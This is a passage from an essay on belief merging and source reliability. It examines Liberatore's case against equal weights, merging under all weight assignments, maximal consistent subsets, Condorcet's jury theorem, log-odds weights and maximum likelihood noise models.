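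A better repair is to look at a single fact instead of the whole conclusion. Suppose there is a seventh pump that neither inspector mentions. It runs in arrangement B but may be on or off in C. With equal weights, we conclude that it is running. If the first inspector's weight is more than twice the second's, we select C and no longer know whether the seventh pump is running. This loss doesn't depend on an exact tie. However, someone who knows the ratio also concludes that the south pumps are all off, so their conclusion is different from "B is true", not simply weaker.

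The example also needs the two sources to use the same scale. If they had only ranked the scenarios, and we turned their ranks into grades of 0, 1 and 2, the pairs of grades would be (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Equal weights would give a three-way tie at 2, and unequal weights would select the favourite of the more reliable source. In this case, knowing more about the sources leads to a stronger conclusion, as it should. B wins in Liberatore's version because both sources put it closer to their favourite than to the scenario they reject, and because a 3 from one source means the same as a 3 from the other. He mentions work by Benferhat and colleagues on a related problem, in which sources assess the reliability of their own statements and may not share a scale.

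None of this makes the example invalid. If the fifth premise is true, one case in which equal weights go wrong refutes a rule that is supposed to always hold.

### Learning more and being less certain

The fifth premise is false as a general rule about information. Chen, van Eeden and Zidek (2010) give a simple counterexample in *Uncertainty and the Conditional Variance*. Suppose a quantity is 2 with probability 0.99, and is otherwise equally likely to be 0 or 1. If we then learn that it is less than 1.5, we go from being 99% confident in one value to giving two values a probability of 0.5 each. The variance, which is the expected squared distance from the mean, rises from about 0.025 to 0.25.

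Nobody in this example has reasoned badly. Chen and colleagues explain that uncertainty can rise when new information contradicts something we had confidently believed about how the quantity arises. They found no general theory of when this happens. If the quantity has a normal distribution, however, learning that it lies within a smaller distance of zero always leaves less variance.

New information may increase our uncertainty in a particular case, but we can't expect it to do so on average. Before we find out whether the quantity is less than 1.5, there is a 99% chance that we will learn that it is 2, which leaves a variance of zero, and a 1% chance that the variance will rise to 0.25. The average variance afterward is therefore 0.0025, about a tenth of the variance we started with.

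Even this weaker rule assumes that we have a single probability for each event. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) studied *probabilistic dilation*, in which new evidence makes people disagree more than they did before, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose that Ann and Ben agree that a fair coin has a probability of 0.5 of having landed heads, but Ann thinks it is 90% likely that it rained in a distant town yesterday, and Ben thinks it is 10% likely. A friend who knows both facts then tells them whether the answers match (heads and rain, or tails and no rain). If they match, Ann's probability for heads becomes 0.9 and Ben's becomes 0.1. If they don't, the numbers are reversed, so Ann and Ben now disagree sharply about the coin either way.

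Merging itself also breaks the general rule. If the only report is that *a* and *b* are both true, we conclude that both are true. If a second source then reports that both are false, equal weights leave all four possibilities tied, so we rightly draw fewer conclusions from two reports than from one.

Liberatore's argument needs only a rule about information on reliability, so it could survive these cases. The closest principle in the literature also covers the reports themselves. In *The basic principles of uncertain information fusion*, Dubois and colleagues (2016) proposed rules for combining incomplete or uncertain information in any formal framework. *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework for Imperfect Information* (2022) lists these rules. One of them, information monotonicity, says roughly that less informative inputs should not produce a more informative result.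 But another, optimism, says to regard all consistent sources as reliable when there is no specific information about them. Someone who follows it may have to withdraw a conclusion after learning that a source is unreliable, so learning more about the sources can leave them knowing less about the world.

A supporter of equal weights can say that equal reliability is a default, to be used until something better is known. People reason from defaults all the time. If you know that it is Tuesday, you may conclude that the bakery is open. If you also know that it is a public holiday, you may have no idea. The extra information weakens your conclusion, but it would be odd to say that you should never have expected the bakery to open on an ordinary Tuesday.

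### An assumption without evidence

A weakness of the bakery comparison is that you had evidence about the bakery, which had been open on most Tuesdays. Similarly, the probability of 0.99 in the example by Chen and colleagues was part of what we knew about the quantity. In both cases, the evidence supported the conclusion that we later gave up. But in Liberatore's example, nobody had any evidence that the two sources were equally reliable.

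The fifth premise is much more plausible if we limit it to such cases and claim only that someone should not hold a conclusion merely because they lack information that could take the conclusion away. This version permits the bakery default and still counts against B. It also fits Liberatore's description of the aim of merging, which is to obtain the most knowledge one can "justifiably and consistently" obtain. Selecting B alone gives us more knowledge than selecting B and C, but only if we are justified in excluding C.

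*Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* takes a similar approach to a related assumption. Belief functions represent how strongly evidence supports various sets of possibilities, and the usual rule for combining them assumes that the sources are independent. When this is in doubt, the paper recommends choosing the least specific of the combinations that minimize conflict between the sources. One advantage is that the reasoning becomes more monotonic, so fewer conclusions have to be withdrawn. The paper claims complete monotonicity only where this doesn't lead to incoherence, so it treats monotonicity as desirable but not required.

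Because its premise is so limited, however, the argument works against equal weights only if we already accept that they have no evidence behind them, and in practice there often is some. B wins whenever neither source has twice the other's weight, so the sources don't have to be exactly equal. Suppose the two inspectors have the same training and several years of experience each. We may not know which is better, but we may have good reason to doubt that either deserves twice the weight of the other. In that case B is well supported, and learning that the ratio was exactly two to one would be a surprise, like the public holiday.

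Liberatore can accept this, because he counts such knowledge as information about reliability. His argument is meant for people who lack even that knowledge, and I see no good answer to it in their case. But the argument applies to fewer real cases than one might expect from the contrast between known and unknown reliability.

### B as a conclusion and B as a best guess

Another criticism of selecting B doesn't rely on the fifth premise. If we are certain of something, we can't coherently think that news which may well arrive would make us doubt it. But anyone who can do the arithmetic knows in advance that they would give up B for C if the first source turned out to have three times the weight of the second, and for A if it were the other way round. If they have no grounds for dismissing these possibilities, they can't be certain of B now.

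This is an objection to treating B as established, but not to treating it as a best guess, since we often expect that our best guesses may change. Calculating with equal weights could be a reasonable way to find a best guess, as long as whoever uses the result knows how easily it could have been different.

The usual way of merging conceals this because it returns only the scenarios with the lowest total. With equal weights, B beats both of its rivals by one point. With two-to-one weights, B and C tie at 3 and A has 6, so A is three points behind B instead of one. Someone who knows the ratio has lost a reason to prefer B to C but gained a strong reason to reject A, and the list of winners shows only the first change.

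A more useful report of the merging would be that B wins if neither source has more than twice the other's weight, and that otherwise the weightier source's favourite wins. This requires no assumptions about the sources. The factory manager can't learn from it whether a south pump is running, but she can learn what she would have to find out about the inspectors. If she can't find that out and has to act today, she needs either a plan that works whichever scenario is true or a probability for each scenario, which would require further assumptions about how the sources make mistakes.

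## Accepting only what holds under every assignment of reliability

The factory manager has no idea how her two inspectors compare in reliability, so any pair of weights may be the right one. In such cases, Liberatore proposes merging the reports once for every possible list of positive whole-number weights, keeping each model that appears in at least one result, and accepting only what is true in all the models kept.

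In the pump example, this rule keeps all three arrangements because each is best under some weights. The manager therefore can't conclude that any south pump is running. If she then learns that the first inspector is exactly twice as reliable as the second, she can rule out A, leaving B and C. This news reduces the number of arrangements from three to two, whereas with equal weights it increased the number from one to two.

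New information about reliability always rules out some lists of weights, and with them any model that was selected only under those lists. It cannot add a model, because the remaining lists were already in use. The method therefore satisfies the principle behind Liberatore's argument against equal weights, that learning more about the sources should never reduce what we know about the world.

A new report, by contrast, can make us withdraw conclusions. When a second source contradicts our only source, all the models that tie under equal weights also remain possible under this rule, so we rightly conclude less than before.

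### Models that win under no weights

There are infinitely many ways to assign weights, but we can exclude some models without trying any weights. One model dominates another if it is at least as close to every report and closer to at least one. Because all weights are positive, the dominating model always has a lower total weighted distance, so merging never selects the dominated model. The same idea is called Pareto dominance in problems with several objectives.

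Here are the Hamming distances for the mayor's three experts:

| State of the hillside | Akai | Bialetti | Connors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, small mass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unstable, small mass | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stable, large mass | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unstable, large mass | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first row dominates the third, and the second dominates the fourth, so the mayor can conclude that the mass is small whatever the weights are. He can't conclude that the subsoil is stable. Unstable subsoil scores higher if Bialetti's weight exceeds the other two combined, so he would at least have known that building a wall was a gamble.

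The conclusion about the mass also shows that the method assumes each source deserves some trust, even though it assumes nothing about how the sources compare. Bialetti and Connors both reported a small mass and Akai didn't mention it, but Bialetti and Connors could both be wrong. The method ignores this possibility because even the smallest positive weight counts in favour of what a source reports. It therefore accepts any report that nobody contradicts, however unreliable its source is.

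### Maximal consistent subsets

Under the drastic distance, we can get the same result more simply from the maximal consistent subsets of the reports. The reports in such a subset can all be true together, but adding any other report would create a contradiction. Liberatore proved that merging under all weights keeps exactly the models in which every report in at least one of these subsets is true.

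The proof uses the drastic distance from a model to a report, which is 0 if the report is true in the model and 1 if it isn't. One model therefore dominates another if it makes all the same reports true and at least one more. The undominated models are those whose true reports form a maximal consistent subset.

It remains to show that each of these models wins under some weights. If there are m reports, we can give a weight of m + 1 to each report that is true in the chosen model and a weight of 1 to the others. The chosen model's total is then at most m. A rival that makes any of the heavily weighted reports false has a total of at least m + 1. A rival that keeps them all true can't make any further report true, so its total is the same as the chosen model's.

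*Combining Knowledge Bases* (Baral, Kraus and colleagues, 1992) describes two witnesses to a murder. John says that the murderer wore an orange coat and no hat, and escaped in a car, which John heard but was too scared to look at. Bill says that the murderer wore a dark coat and no hat, and drove off in a pink Mercedes. If we treat each statement as a separate report, only the two about the coat conflict. The reports therefore have two maximal consistent subsets, one with the orange coat and one with the dark coat. Both subsets include the reports that the murderer wore no hat and drove off in a pink Mercedes, so we accept these and leave the colour of the coat open.

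We can conclude less if we treat each witness's whole story as a single report. The stories contradict each other, so each is a maximal consistent subset by itself. Both still imply that there was no hat and that the murderer left in a car. But John's story is compatible with any make of car, so we can no longer conclude that it was a Mercedes, even though nobody disputed that.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez object that methods based on maximal consistent subsets don't keep a record of which source supplied what, and so can't take account of majorities. Liberatore replies that this is a fault only if we know something about the sources' reliability. If two sources deny *x* and one affirms it, the one that affirms it may be more reliable than the other two together. *The basic principles of uncertain information fusion* supports maximal consistent subsets on different grounds, but only when each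 report is taken to rule out impossible values. If the reports instead pick out the most plausible values, its principles lead to other methods.

Liberatore's theorem applies when every source supplies one report. If a source supplies several, they all share its weight, which can exclude some combinations. Suppose one traffic service reports that a bridge, a tunnel and a ferry are all open. Another reports that the bridge and the tunnel are closed, and a third that the bridge and the ferry are closed. Considered separately, the statements allow all eight combinations of open and closed. But to believe that the bridge is open, we must give the first service at least as much weight as the other two combined. It then outweighs each of the others, so we must also believe its reports that the tunnel and the ferry are open. Whatever the weights, then, if the bridge is open, so are the tunnel and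 the ferry, which excludes three of the eight combinations.

### Compromises under the Hamming distance

Because the Hamming distance can take more than two values, a model may be undominated and still not be the closest under any assignment of weights. Suppose that D replaces B among the possible arrangements of the pumps. In D, one pump is running in each building, so each inspector is wrong about two pumps.

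| Arrangement | First inspector's errors | Second inspector's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: three south pumps | 3 | 0 | 3w₁ |
| D: one pump in each building | 2 | 2 | 2w₁ + 2w₂ |
| C: three north pumps | 0 | 3 | 3w₂ |

Neither A nor C dominates D. But D does as well as A only if w₁ is at least twice w₂, and as well as C only if w₂ is at least twice w₁. No positive weights meet both conditions, so merging never selects D.

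Liberatore explains this with a drawing. Each arrangement is a point whose coordinates are the two inspectors' errors, and a perfect arrangement would be at the origin. A pair of weights determines the slope of a ruler, which we slide away from the origin until it touches a point. A light at the origin would illuminate the points that some ruler touches first. B, at (1, 1), is closer to the origin than the line from A to C, so some rulers reach it first. D, at (2, 2), is behind that line, so every ruler reaches another point before it.

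Whether D can be ruled out under every assignment of reliability depends on how we add up the errors. If we square them first, D has a total of 8 with equal weights and A and C have 9 each, so D is selected. Liberatore also considers Gmax, the method that protected the most dissatisfied co-owner of the block of flats, and shows that when we consider all weights, it keeps every undominated model. He claims that the result is then the same as with maximal consistent subsets for any distance, but this holds only for the drastic distance. Under the Hamming distance, Gmax can select B, in which neither inspector's report is true. Trying every list of weights makes us cautious about reliability, but we still have to choose a distance and a way of adding it up.

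We also can't replace all the lists with a single one. A single list would select A, B and C only if they tied, so 3w₁ and 3w₂ would both have to equal w₁ + w₂, which is impossible for positive weights. Two lists are enough, because weights of 1 and 2 select A and B, and weights of 2 and 1 select B and C.

The number of lists we need can grow quickly. If we merge the reports from ten such factories, each with its own two inspectors, every factory needs both pairs of weights in every combination with the others, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists. Twenty factories need more than a million. The number is always finite, since one list for each selected model is enough, and with only two reports it grows no faster than the number of facts. Working with maximal consistent subsets doesn't avoid the problem. Destercke and Antoine, who use them to merge sets of probabilities, note that finding them is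 generally NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### When one source is entirely right

Sometimes we know a little more about the sources' reliability. In the example of the cardiologist, the pulmonologist and the allergist, Liberatore assumes that one of them is right about everything, but we don't know which. The other doctors' opinions can only add details.

We express this by giving one source a large weight and all the others a weight of 1, and repeating this for each source in turn. The large weight must make it worse to contradict the favoured source on one fact than to contradict all the others on every fact. With m reports about n facts, a weight of nm + 1 is enough under the Hamming distance.

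For example, the cardiologist may report heart disease and no lung disease, while the pulmonologist reports lung disease and no heart disease. The allergist reports an allergy, no heart disease and no lung disease. With three reports about three facts, the large weight is 10. If we favour the cardiologist, the patient has heart disease, no lung disease and an allergy, because only the allergist mentioned allergies. If we favour the pulmonologist, the patient has lung disease, no heart disease and an allergy. If we favour the allergist, the patient has only an allergy. We can conclude that the patient has an allergy and doesn't have both heart disease and lung disease.

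Equal weights would select only the allergy, with a total of 2 against 3 for each of the other two diagnoses. They would rule out heart disease, although the cardiologist reported it, just because the allergist's opinion lies between those of the other doctors.

This method is a form of disjunctive merging, which keeps only models in which at least one report is true, if the integrity constraints allow any such models. For two reports without integrity constraints, this method gives the same result as Liberatore and Schaerf's 1998 method, which compares every model of one report with every model of the other and keeps both members of the closest pairs.

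In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2009) defend the disjunctive condition as a form of unanimity and prove that it is equivalent to accepting whatever follows from every individual report. If one source reports that *a* and *b* are both true and another that both are false, they agree that *a* and *b* have the same truth value. Disjunctive merging preserves this agreement. Merging under all weights with the Hamming distance loses it, even though the method is meant to be cautious about unreliable sources, because it also allows models in which only one of the two is true.

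The drawback of disjunctive merging is that it excludes every compromise that no source has proposed. Konieczny and Pino Pérez think this is sometimes an advantage, for example when several doctors recommend different treatments and a mixture of them would be a bad idea. For the pumps, it reverses the result of equal weights:

| What we assume about the inspectors | Arrangements we keep | What the manager can conclude |
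|---|---|---|
| They are equally reliable | B | Pumps are running in both buildings |
| One of them is entirely right | A and C | One building is idle |
| Nothing | A, B and C | Only what she knew before the inspection |

Liberatore regards disjunctive merging as the right way to apply the principle of indifference to sources, because indifference is then "realized by symmetry, not equality". But all three rows of the table are symmetrical, since swapping the inspectors would change none of the assumptions. We therefore can't use symmetry to choose between the rows, just as the symmetry of the circle couldn't settle Bertrand's question about chords. The second row also assumes that at least one source is entirely right. This may be plausible for the doctors, but two building inspectors can easily both make mistakes. Liberatore doesn't recommend disjunctive merging for all cases, and says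 that forcing indifference on every method would be a gross mistake.

### Which conditions for merging survive

Merging under all weights meets most of Konieczny and Pino Pérez's conditions for reasonable merging. The result obeys the integrity constraints, is consistent whenever the constraints are, and is just the combination of the reports if they don't conflict.

It also meets IC3 and IC4, the conditions on anonymity and fairness that unequal fixed weights violate. If two sources swap their reports, the result stays the same, because for every list that favours one source, another list favours the other. Anonymity therefore doesn't require us to assume that the sources are equally reliable.

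IC8 fails. Under IC8, if we learn a new integrity constraint and some of the models we had selected are still possible, we must not bring back a model that we had rejected. Suppose the manager has excluded D in favour of A and C, and then learns that the north building can't run three pumps at once. This removes C. A is still possible, but D now wins if the first inspector has more than twice the second one's weight.

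The return of D is reasonable. Someone who trusts the first inspector much more than the second would prefer C, and if C is impossible, they should prefer the arrangement with one north pump to the arrangement with none. Liberatore concludes that IC8 is at fault. He also proves that no ranking of the models, even an incomplete one, could reproduce the method's results, because A and C together exclude D although neither beats it alone.

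A condition called IC6 fails too, although Liberatore lists it among those that survive. It requires that if two groups' results have some models in common, merging all the reports keeps only those models. For example, one group might have two sources, who report *x* and not-*x*, and another a single source, who reports *x*. The first group's result leaves *x* open and the second's is *x*, so IC6 requires the merged result to be *x*. But merging all three reports leaves *x* open, because the source that denies it may outweigh both others. Konieczny and Pino Pérez also note that the basic method of maximal consistent subsets violates IC6.

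### One dissenter against a thousand

The same thing happens however many sources support *x*. If a thousand sources report *x* and one denies it, the dissenter prevails when its weight is more than 1,000 and each of the others has a weight of 1. More generally, any report that is compatible with the integrity constraints prevails if its weight is large enough. Merging under all weights therefore never reaches a conclusion that contradicts any such report.

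Majority, the condition that a report should prevail if enough sources support it, therefore fails. Liberatore thinks it should fail when we know nothing about the sources' reliability, since many people can share the same mistake. His examples are the widespread beliefs that Napoleon was short and that sunflowers in bloom turn to follow the sun.

These examples show that a majority can be wrong, but not that its size is irrelevant. We know the beliefs are false because historians and botanists have better evidence, and that is information about reliability. Many people who hold such beliefs also got them from each other. A thousand people who had each measured Napoleon would be much harder to dismiss.

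Merging under all weights can't distinguish a repeated report from independent reports that agree, because adding copies of a report never changes the result. Two copies with weights of 3 and 4 have the same effect as one copy with a weight of 7. We can also replace one copy with two, each with the original weight, if we double all the other weights. The possible results are therefore the same for any number of copies. This prevents a source from gaining influence by repeating itself, but it also means that a thousand independent measurements that agree count no more than one.

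A quota is one way to reduce the power of a single dissenter. Everaere and colleagues study methods that keep only the models that make at least a certain number or percentage of the reports true. With a quota of two reports, the lone source that denies *x* no longer has any effect. If the quota is too high, it may rule out every model, so they also consider the highest quota that some model can meet, which keeps the models that make the most reports true. Choosing a quota of two means assuming that at least two sources are right, and someone who knows nothing about the sources can't be sure of that either.

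### Limiting the weights

Liberatore offers another solution, which is to limit the weights. He proves that if all weights are below some constant, a group of sources prevails once its reports have been repeated often enough. For example, if weights can only be between 1 and 10, eleven sources that report *x* have a combined weight of at least 11, so they outweigh a single dissenter, whose weight is at most 10.

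This is a good reply to the complaint that one dissenter can block everything, but it requires some information about reliability. Liberatore's theorem holds for any constant limit, however large, so it doesn't help us choose one. Eleven sources can overrule a dissenter if the limit is 10, but even a thousand can't if it is 10,000.

The limit could come from what we know about the sources' training and equipment, or from earlier cases. *Belief revision by examples* studies how to infer the reliability of sources from the known result of a previous merging. If the inspectors once disagreed about the pumps in the same way, and B was the correct result of merging their reports, neither can have more than twice the other's weight. But the truth in a single case is weak evidence about the weights, since even the best weights sometimes select the wrong arrangement, and the inspectors may know one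 factory better than another.

Liberatore's earlier test of rankings is less useful here, because we can know that one source is better than another without knowing whether the ratio of their weights is 1.1 or 1,000.

If we have no basis for choosing a limit, picking one anyway is a guess, much like giving every source a weight of 1. We can, however, work out how large the differences in reliability would have to be to overturn a conclusion:

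| Conclusion with equal weights | When it holds |
|---|---|
| The mass on the hillside is small | Whatever the weights are |
| The subsoil is stable | If every expert has less than twice any other's weight |
| Arrangement B is correct | If each inspector has less than twice the other's weight |
| *x* is true, according to 1,000 sources against one | If the dissenter has less than 1,000 times any other source's weight |

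It is usually easier to judge whether one source could deserve twice the weight of another than to say exactly what their weights are. The mayor had no grounds to rule out a ratio of two between his experts, so he shouldn't have relied on the subsoil being stable. Someone with a thousand independent measurements on one side and a single measurement on the other can often rule out a ratio of a thousand, even without knowing which of the thousand are best.

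## When equal weights give the best estimate of the truth

Accepting only what holds under every assignment of weights can leave several answers open. Someone who has to act on one of them will want the answer most likely to be true, which depends on how the sources make mistakes. For a single yes-or-no question, a few assumptions about those mistakes justify equal weights, even if some sources are much more reliable than others.

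### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet calculated how often a majority of voters is right. His theorem concerns an odd number of voters who answer a yes-or-no question. Before they vote, both answers are equally likely to be correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct one, whatever the others choose. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches 1 if p is above 1/2, approaches 0 if p is below 1/2, and stays at 1/2 if p is exactly 1/2.

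Suppose each of three voters is right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five voters this rises to 68.3%, and with 101 voters to about 98%.

The theorem assumes equal reliability, so it doesn't tell us what to do when some voters are better than others.

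### The best weights when reliability is known

The economists Nitzan and Paroush published the best rule for voters of known but unequal reliability in 1982. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, explored what it implies. If the sources make their mistakes independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a source that is right with probability p should have the weight

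w = log(p/(1 − p)),

and we should choose the answer with the larger total weight. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the source is right, so people call these log-odds weights.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that Source 1 answers yes and Sources 2 and 3 answer no. If the correct answer is yes, these reports have a probability of p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). If it is no, they have a probability of (1 − p₁)p₂p₃. Yes is therefore the likelier answer if

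p₁/(1 − p₁) > p₂/(1 − p₂) × p₃/(1 − p₃).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the inequality then compares the weight for yes with the total weight for no. With natural logarithms, the weights are these:

| Probability of being right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

A source that is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so its report counts as evidence for the opposite answer. A modest difference in accuracy can produce a large difference in weight. For example, a source that is right 69% of the time deserves twice the weight of one that is right 60% of the time.

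Shapley and Grofman consider five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority is right in 87.7% of cases, less often than either of the two best people alone. Log-odds weights raise the figure to 92.7%. With these weights, the two best people decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

A source's weight depends only on its own reliability, but its influence also depends on the other sources. If three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the most reliable person outweighs the other two combined, so the best rule is to follow that person alone. If the least reliable person improves to 65%, no one outweighs the other two combined, and a simple majority becomes the best rule.

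The weights don't have to be very accurate. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) describes five experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. With the best possible weights, the best expert outweighs the other four combined, and the accuracy is 90%, compared with 82% for a simple majority. Weights from a judge who is right only 60% of the time, and who rates each expert by how often the two of them would agree, still give an accuracy of 89.8%.

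### Equal weights without equal reliability

Now suppose that nobody knows how reliable any particular source is. Let the reliabilities be independent draws from one distribution, whose mean is m. The probability that a given source is right about the question is then its average possible reliability, which is m. Since the draws are independent and so are the mistakes, the probability that k particular sources are right and the other n − k are wrong is

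mᵏ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

However much the sources differ, only the mean m of the distribution of their reliabilities matters for a single yes-or-no question. It is as if every source were right with probability m, so every source should have the same weight, log(m/(1 − m)). If m is above 1/2, this weight is positive, and no other way of using the reports is right more often than a simple majority.

If a source's reliability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then m is 1/2 and every weight is zero, so we would learn nothing from even a thousand unanimous reports. To justify following the majority, we need some reason to think the sources are better than chance on average, and we don't have one if we know nothing about their reliability.

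The reliabilities don't have to be independent draws. Suppose we know that one of three sources is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, but not which is which. These are the probabilities for the number of sources that are right:

| Sources that are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.324 |
| 2 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.192 |
| 0 | 0.016 |

The majority is right in 0.324 + 0.468 = 79.2% of cases, compared with 70% for a source picked at random and 90% for the expert. Not knowing who the expert is therefore lowers our accuracy by almost eleven percentage points, but equal weights are still the best we can do.

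Quantities are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same when we relabel them. The three sources in this example are exchangeable in whether they are right, because we know the same about each. Shapley and Grofman show when a simple majority is best for such sources. For every number k greater than half the number of sources, it must be more likely that exactly k are right than that exactly k are wrong. In the example, all three sources are right with probability 0.324 and wrong with probability 0.016, while exactly two are right with probability 0.468 and wrong with probability 0.192, so the condition holds.

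Equal weights are best here, but treating the sources as equally reliable would understate how informative their agreement is, as with the leak sensors. If all three agree, the probability that they are right is 0.324/0.340, or about 0.95. It would be about 0.93 if each source were right 70% of the time.

Exchangeability alone does not guarantee that following the majority is best, as another of Shapley and Grofman's examples shows. One of three sources is certain to be wrong, and the other two are each right 90% of the time, but we don't know which is which, so each source has a 60% chance of being right. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority but reject a unanimous verdict. This rule is right 82% of the time, compared with 81% for always following the majority.

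With nine sources in three such groups, a majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time. If each group first decides by majority and the three groups then vote, the result is right 90.5% of the time. Equal weights for the nine sources are therefore no longer best if we know which sources belong together.

### How often is the majority rule the best rule?

Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about equal weights. Sapir compares the majority rule with the expert rule, which follows only the most reliable member of a group. Sapir assumes that the members' log-odds weights are independent draws from an exponential distribution, so small weights are common and large ones rare. For a group of five, the probability of being the best rule is 0.312 for the expert rule and only 0.010 for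 the majority rule.

The expert rule is best when one member outweighs all the others combined. Sapir shows that this has probability n/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n members. A given member outweighs one other member with probability 1/2. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, any excess has the same distribution as the original weight, so the probability that this excess outweighs a second member is again 1/2, and so on.

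In larger groups both probabilities fall, but the probability for the majority rule falls much faster. With eleven members, the expert rule is best with a probability of about 1 in 100, and the majority rule with a probability of about 1 in 100 million. The result doesn't depend much on the exponential distribution. If the reliabilities of five members are instead uniform between 1/2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.199 for the expert rule and 0.022 for the majority rule.

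This is consistent with the case for the majority, because Sapir's probabilities are about which rule would be best if we knew everyone's reliability. There is a 0.312 probability that some member outweighs the other four, but we can't follow that member without knowing who it is.

If we pick one member at random, the chance that this member outweighs the rest is a fifth of 0.312, or about 0.06, which is six times the figure for the majority rule. But a rule that is rarely the best can still be nearly the best most of the time. If the exponential distribution has a mean of 1, a randomly chosen member is right 69.3% of the time, and a majority of five is right 82.8% of the time. Someone who could always identify and follow the best member would be right 86.8% of the time.

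### When answers can be more or less wrong

A source can be wrong about a yes-or-no question in only one way, but an inspector in the factory with two buildings may be wrong about one pump or about three. When errors can differ like this, not knowing which source is better can have very different consequences from giving both the same weight.

Recall that the first inspector is wrong about three pumps in arrangement A, one in B and none in C, and that the second is wrong about none, one and three. To get probabilities from these distances, we can assume that all three arrangements are equally likely beforehand, and that the probability of the reports in a given arrangement is proportional to

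exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, d₁ and d₂ are the distances, and the constant of proportionality is always the same. The following calculation does not come from Liberatore or any other published work.

| Weights of the two inspectors | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 3 and 1 | less than 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | less than 0.01 |
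| Either 3 and 1 or 1 and 3, with equal probability | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

If one inspector has a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 1, B has a probability of 0.27 whichever of them is better, so its probability is still 0.27 when we don't know who is better. Equal weights of 2 match the average weight of each inspector, but they give B, the least likely arrangement, a probability of 0.79. Similarly, the probability of drawing two balls of the same colour from Liberatore's urn was 5/9 whichever colour the unknown balls were.

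This gives us an objection to equal weights without assuming that more information about the sources should never weaken a conclusion. Its force depends on how much the inspectors' weights differ. If the weights are 2.5 and 1.5 but we don't know which inspector has which, B has a probability of 0.61. When the weights average 2, B remains the most likely arrangement until one weight is about 2.6 times the other.

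The last row of the table is still symmetric between the inspectors, since A and C have the same probability. But no single pair of equal weights could produce it, because equal positive weights always give B a higher probability than A or C.

### What the standard methods assume about mistakes

A maximum likelihood estimate is the answer that makes the reports we received most probable. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, investigate which merging methods give such estimates. They use noise models, which specify how probable every possible set of reports is in each possible state of the world. A noise model may satisfy two conditions:

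- **Independence.** What one source reports doesn't depend on what the others report, once we know the true state.
- **Uniformity.** All sources have the same probability of including any given state among those that their reports allow.

Uniformity is a kind of equal reliability. In the simplest noise model that meets both conditions, each source considers every state separately and has the same probability, below 1/2, of misclassifying it, either by ruling out the true state or by allowing a false one. The most likely state is then the one that the most reports allow, which the sum of drastic distances also selects.

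Everaere and colleagues tested this by simulation, using ten facts, which give 1,024 possible states. Even when every source misclassified 30% of those states, 30 sources were enough to identify the true state more than 90% of the time.

The sum of Hamming distances has a similar justification. Suppose that each source gives a complete description of the world and is wrong about each of n facts with probability q, independently of the others. A report that is wrong about d facts then has a probability of

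qᵈ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵈ.

If q is below 1/2, the description with the smallest total Hamming distance from the reports is the most likely. If q differs between sources, each source's distance must be multiplied by log((1 − q)/q), the log-odds weight again.

Everaere and colleagues claim this result for a more complicated model, in which a report can allow several states and is less likely to allow states further from the truth. Their proof has a gap, because it considers only the nearest state that each report allows. Suppose a single source reports that *a* and *b* are not both true. Merging with the Hamming distance keeps all three states that the report allows. In their noise model, however, this report is more probable if neither is true than if only one is.

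They also state that every maximum likelihood method satisfies IC3, the condition that implies anonymity, whatever the noise model. This can't be true without some further assumption like uniformity. Suppose one source is wrong 10% of the time and another 40% of the time. If the better source reports *x* and the worse one reports not-*x*, then *x* is more likely. If they swap reports, not-*x* is more likely, but IC3 requires the result to stay the same.

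Anonymity requires the probability of the reports to stay the same when the sources swap them. Uniformity doesn't quite guarantee this, because it compares the sources on one state at a time and not on their whole reports. Anonymity can also hold without uniformity, as in the example with one expert and two weaker sources. Swapping their reports doesn't change their probability, because we don't know which source is the expert.

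### Learning from track records

The case for equal weights is strongest when we have a single question and no record of the sources' earlier reports. If we can check some of a source's earlier reports, we can use the same Beta distributions as for the untested coin, with the source's reliability in place of the coin's bias. Suppose we begin with Beta(3, 2), so that an untested source is right with probability 3/5. Each correct report then adds 1 to the first parameter, and each mistake adds 1 to the second. For the next yes-or-no question, only the mean of the distribution matters, so the best weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the first parameter to the second.

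| Track record | Parameters | Probability of being right next time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 6 right out of 10 | 9, 6 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 3 right out of 3 | 6, 2 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 9 right out of 10 | 12, 3 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

A source that was right nine times out of ten outweighs three untested sources but not four. A source that was right six times out of ten has the same weight as an untested one, although we know more about it. The sources start with equal weights, but the weights stay equal only if the sources' records are equally good.

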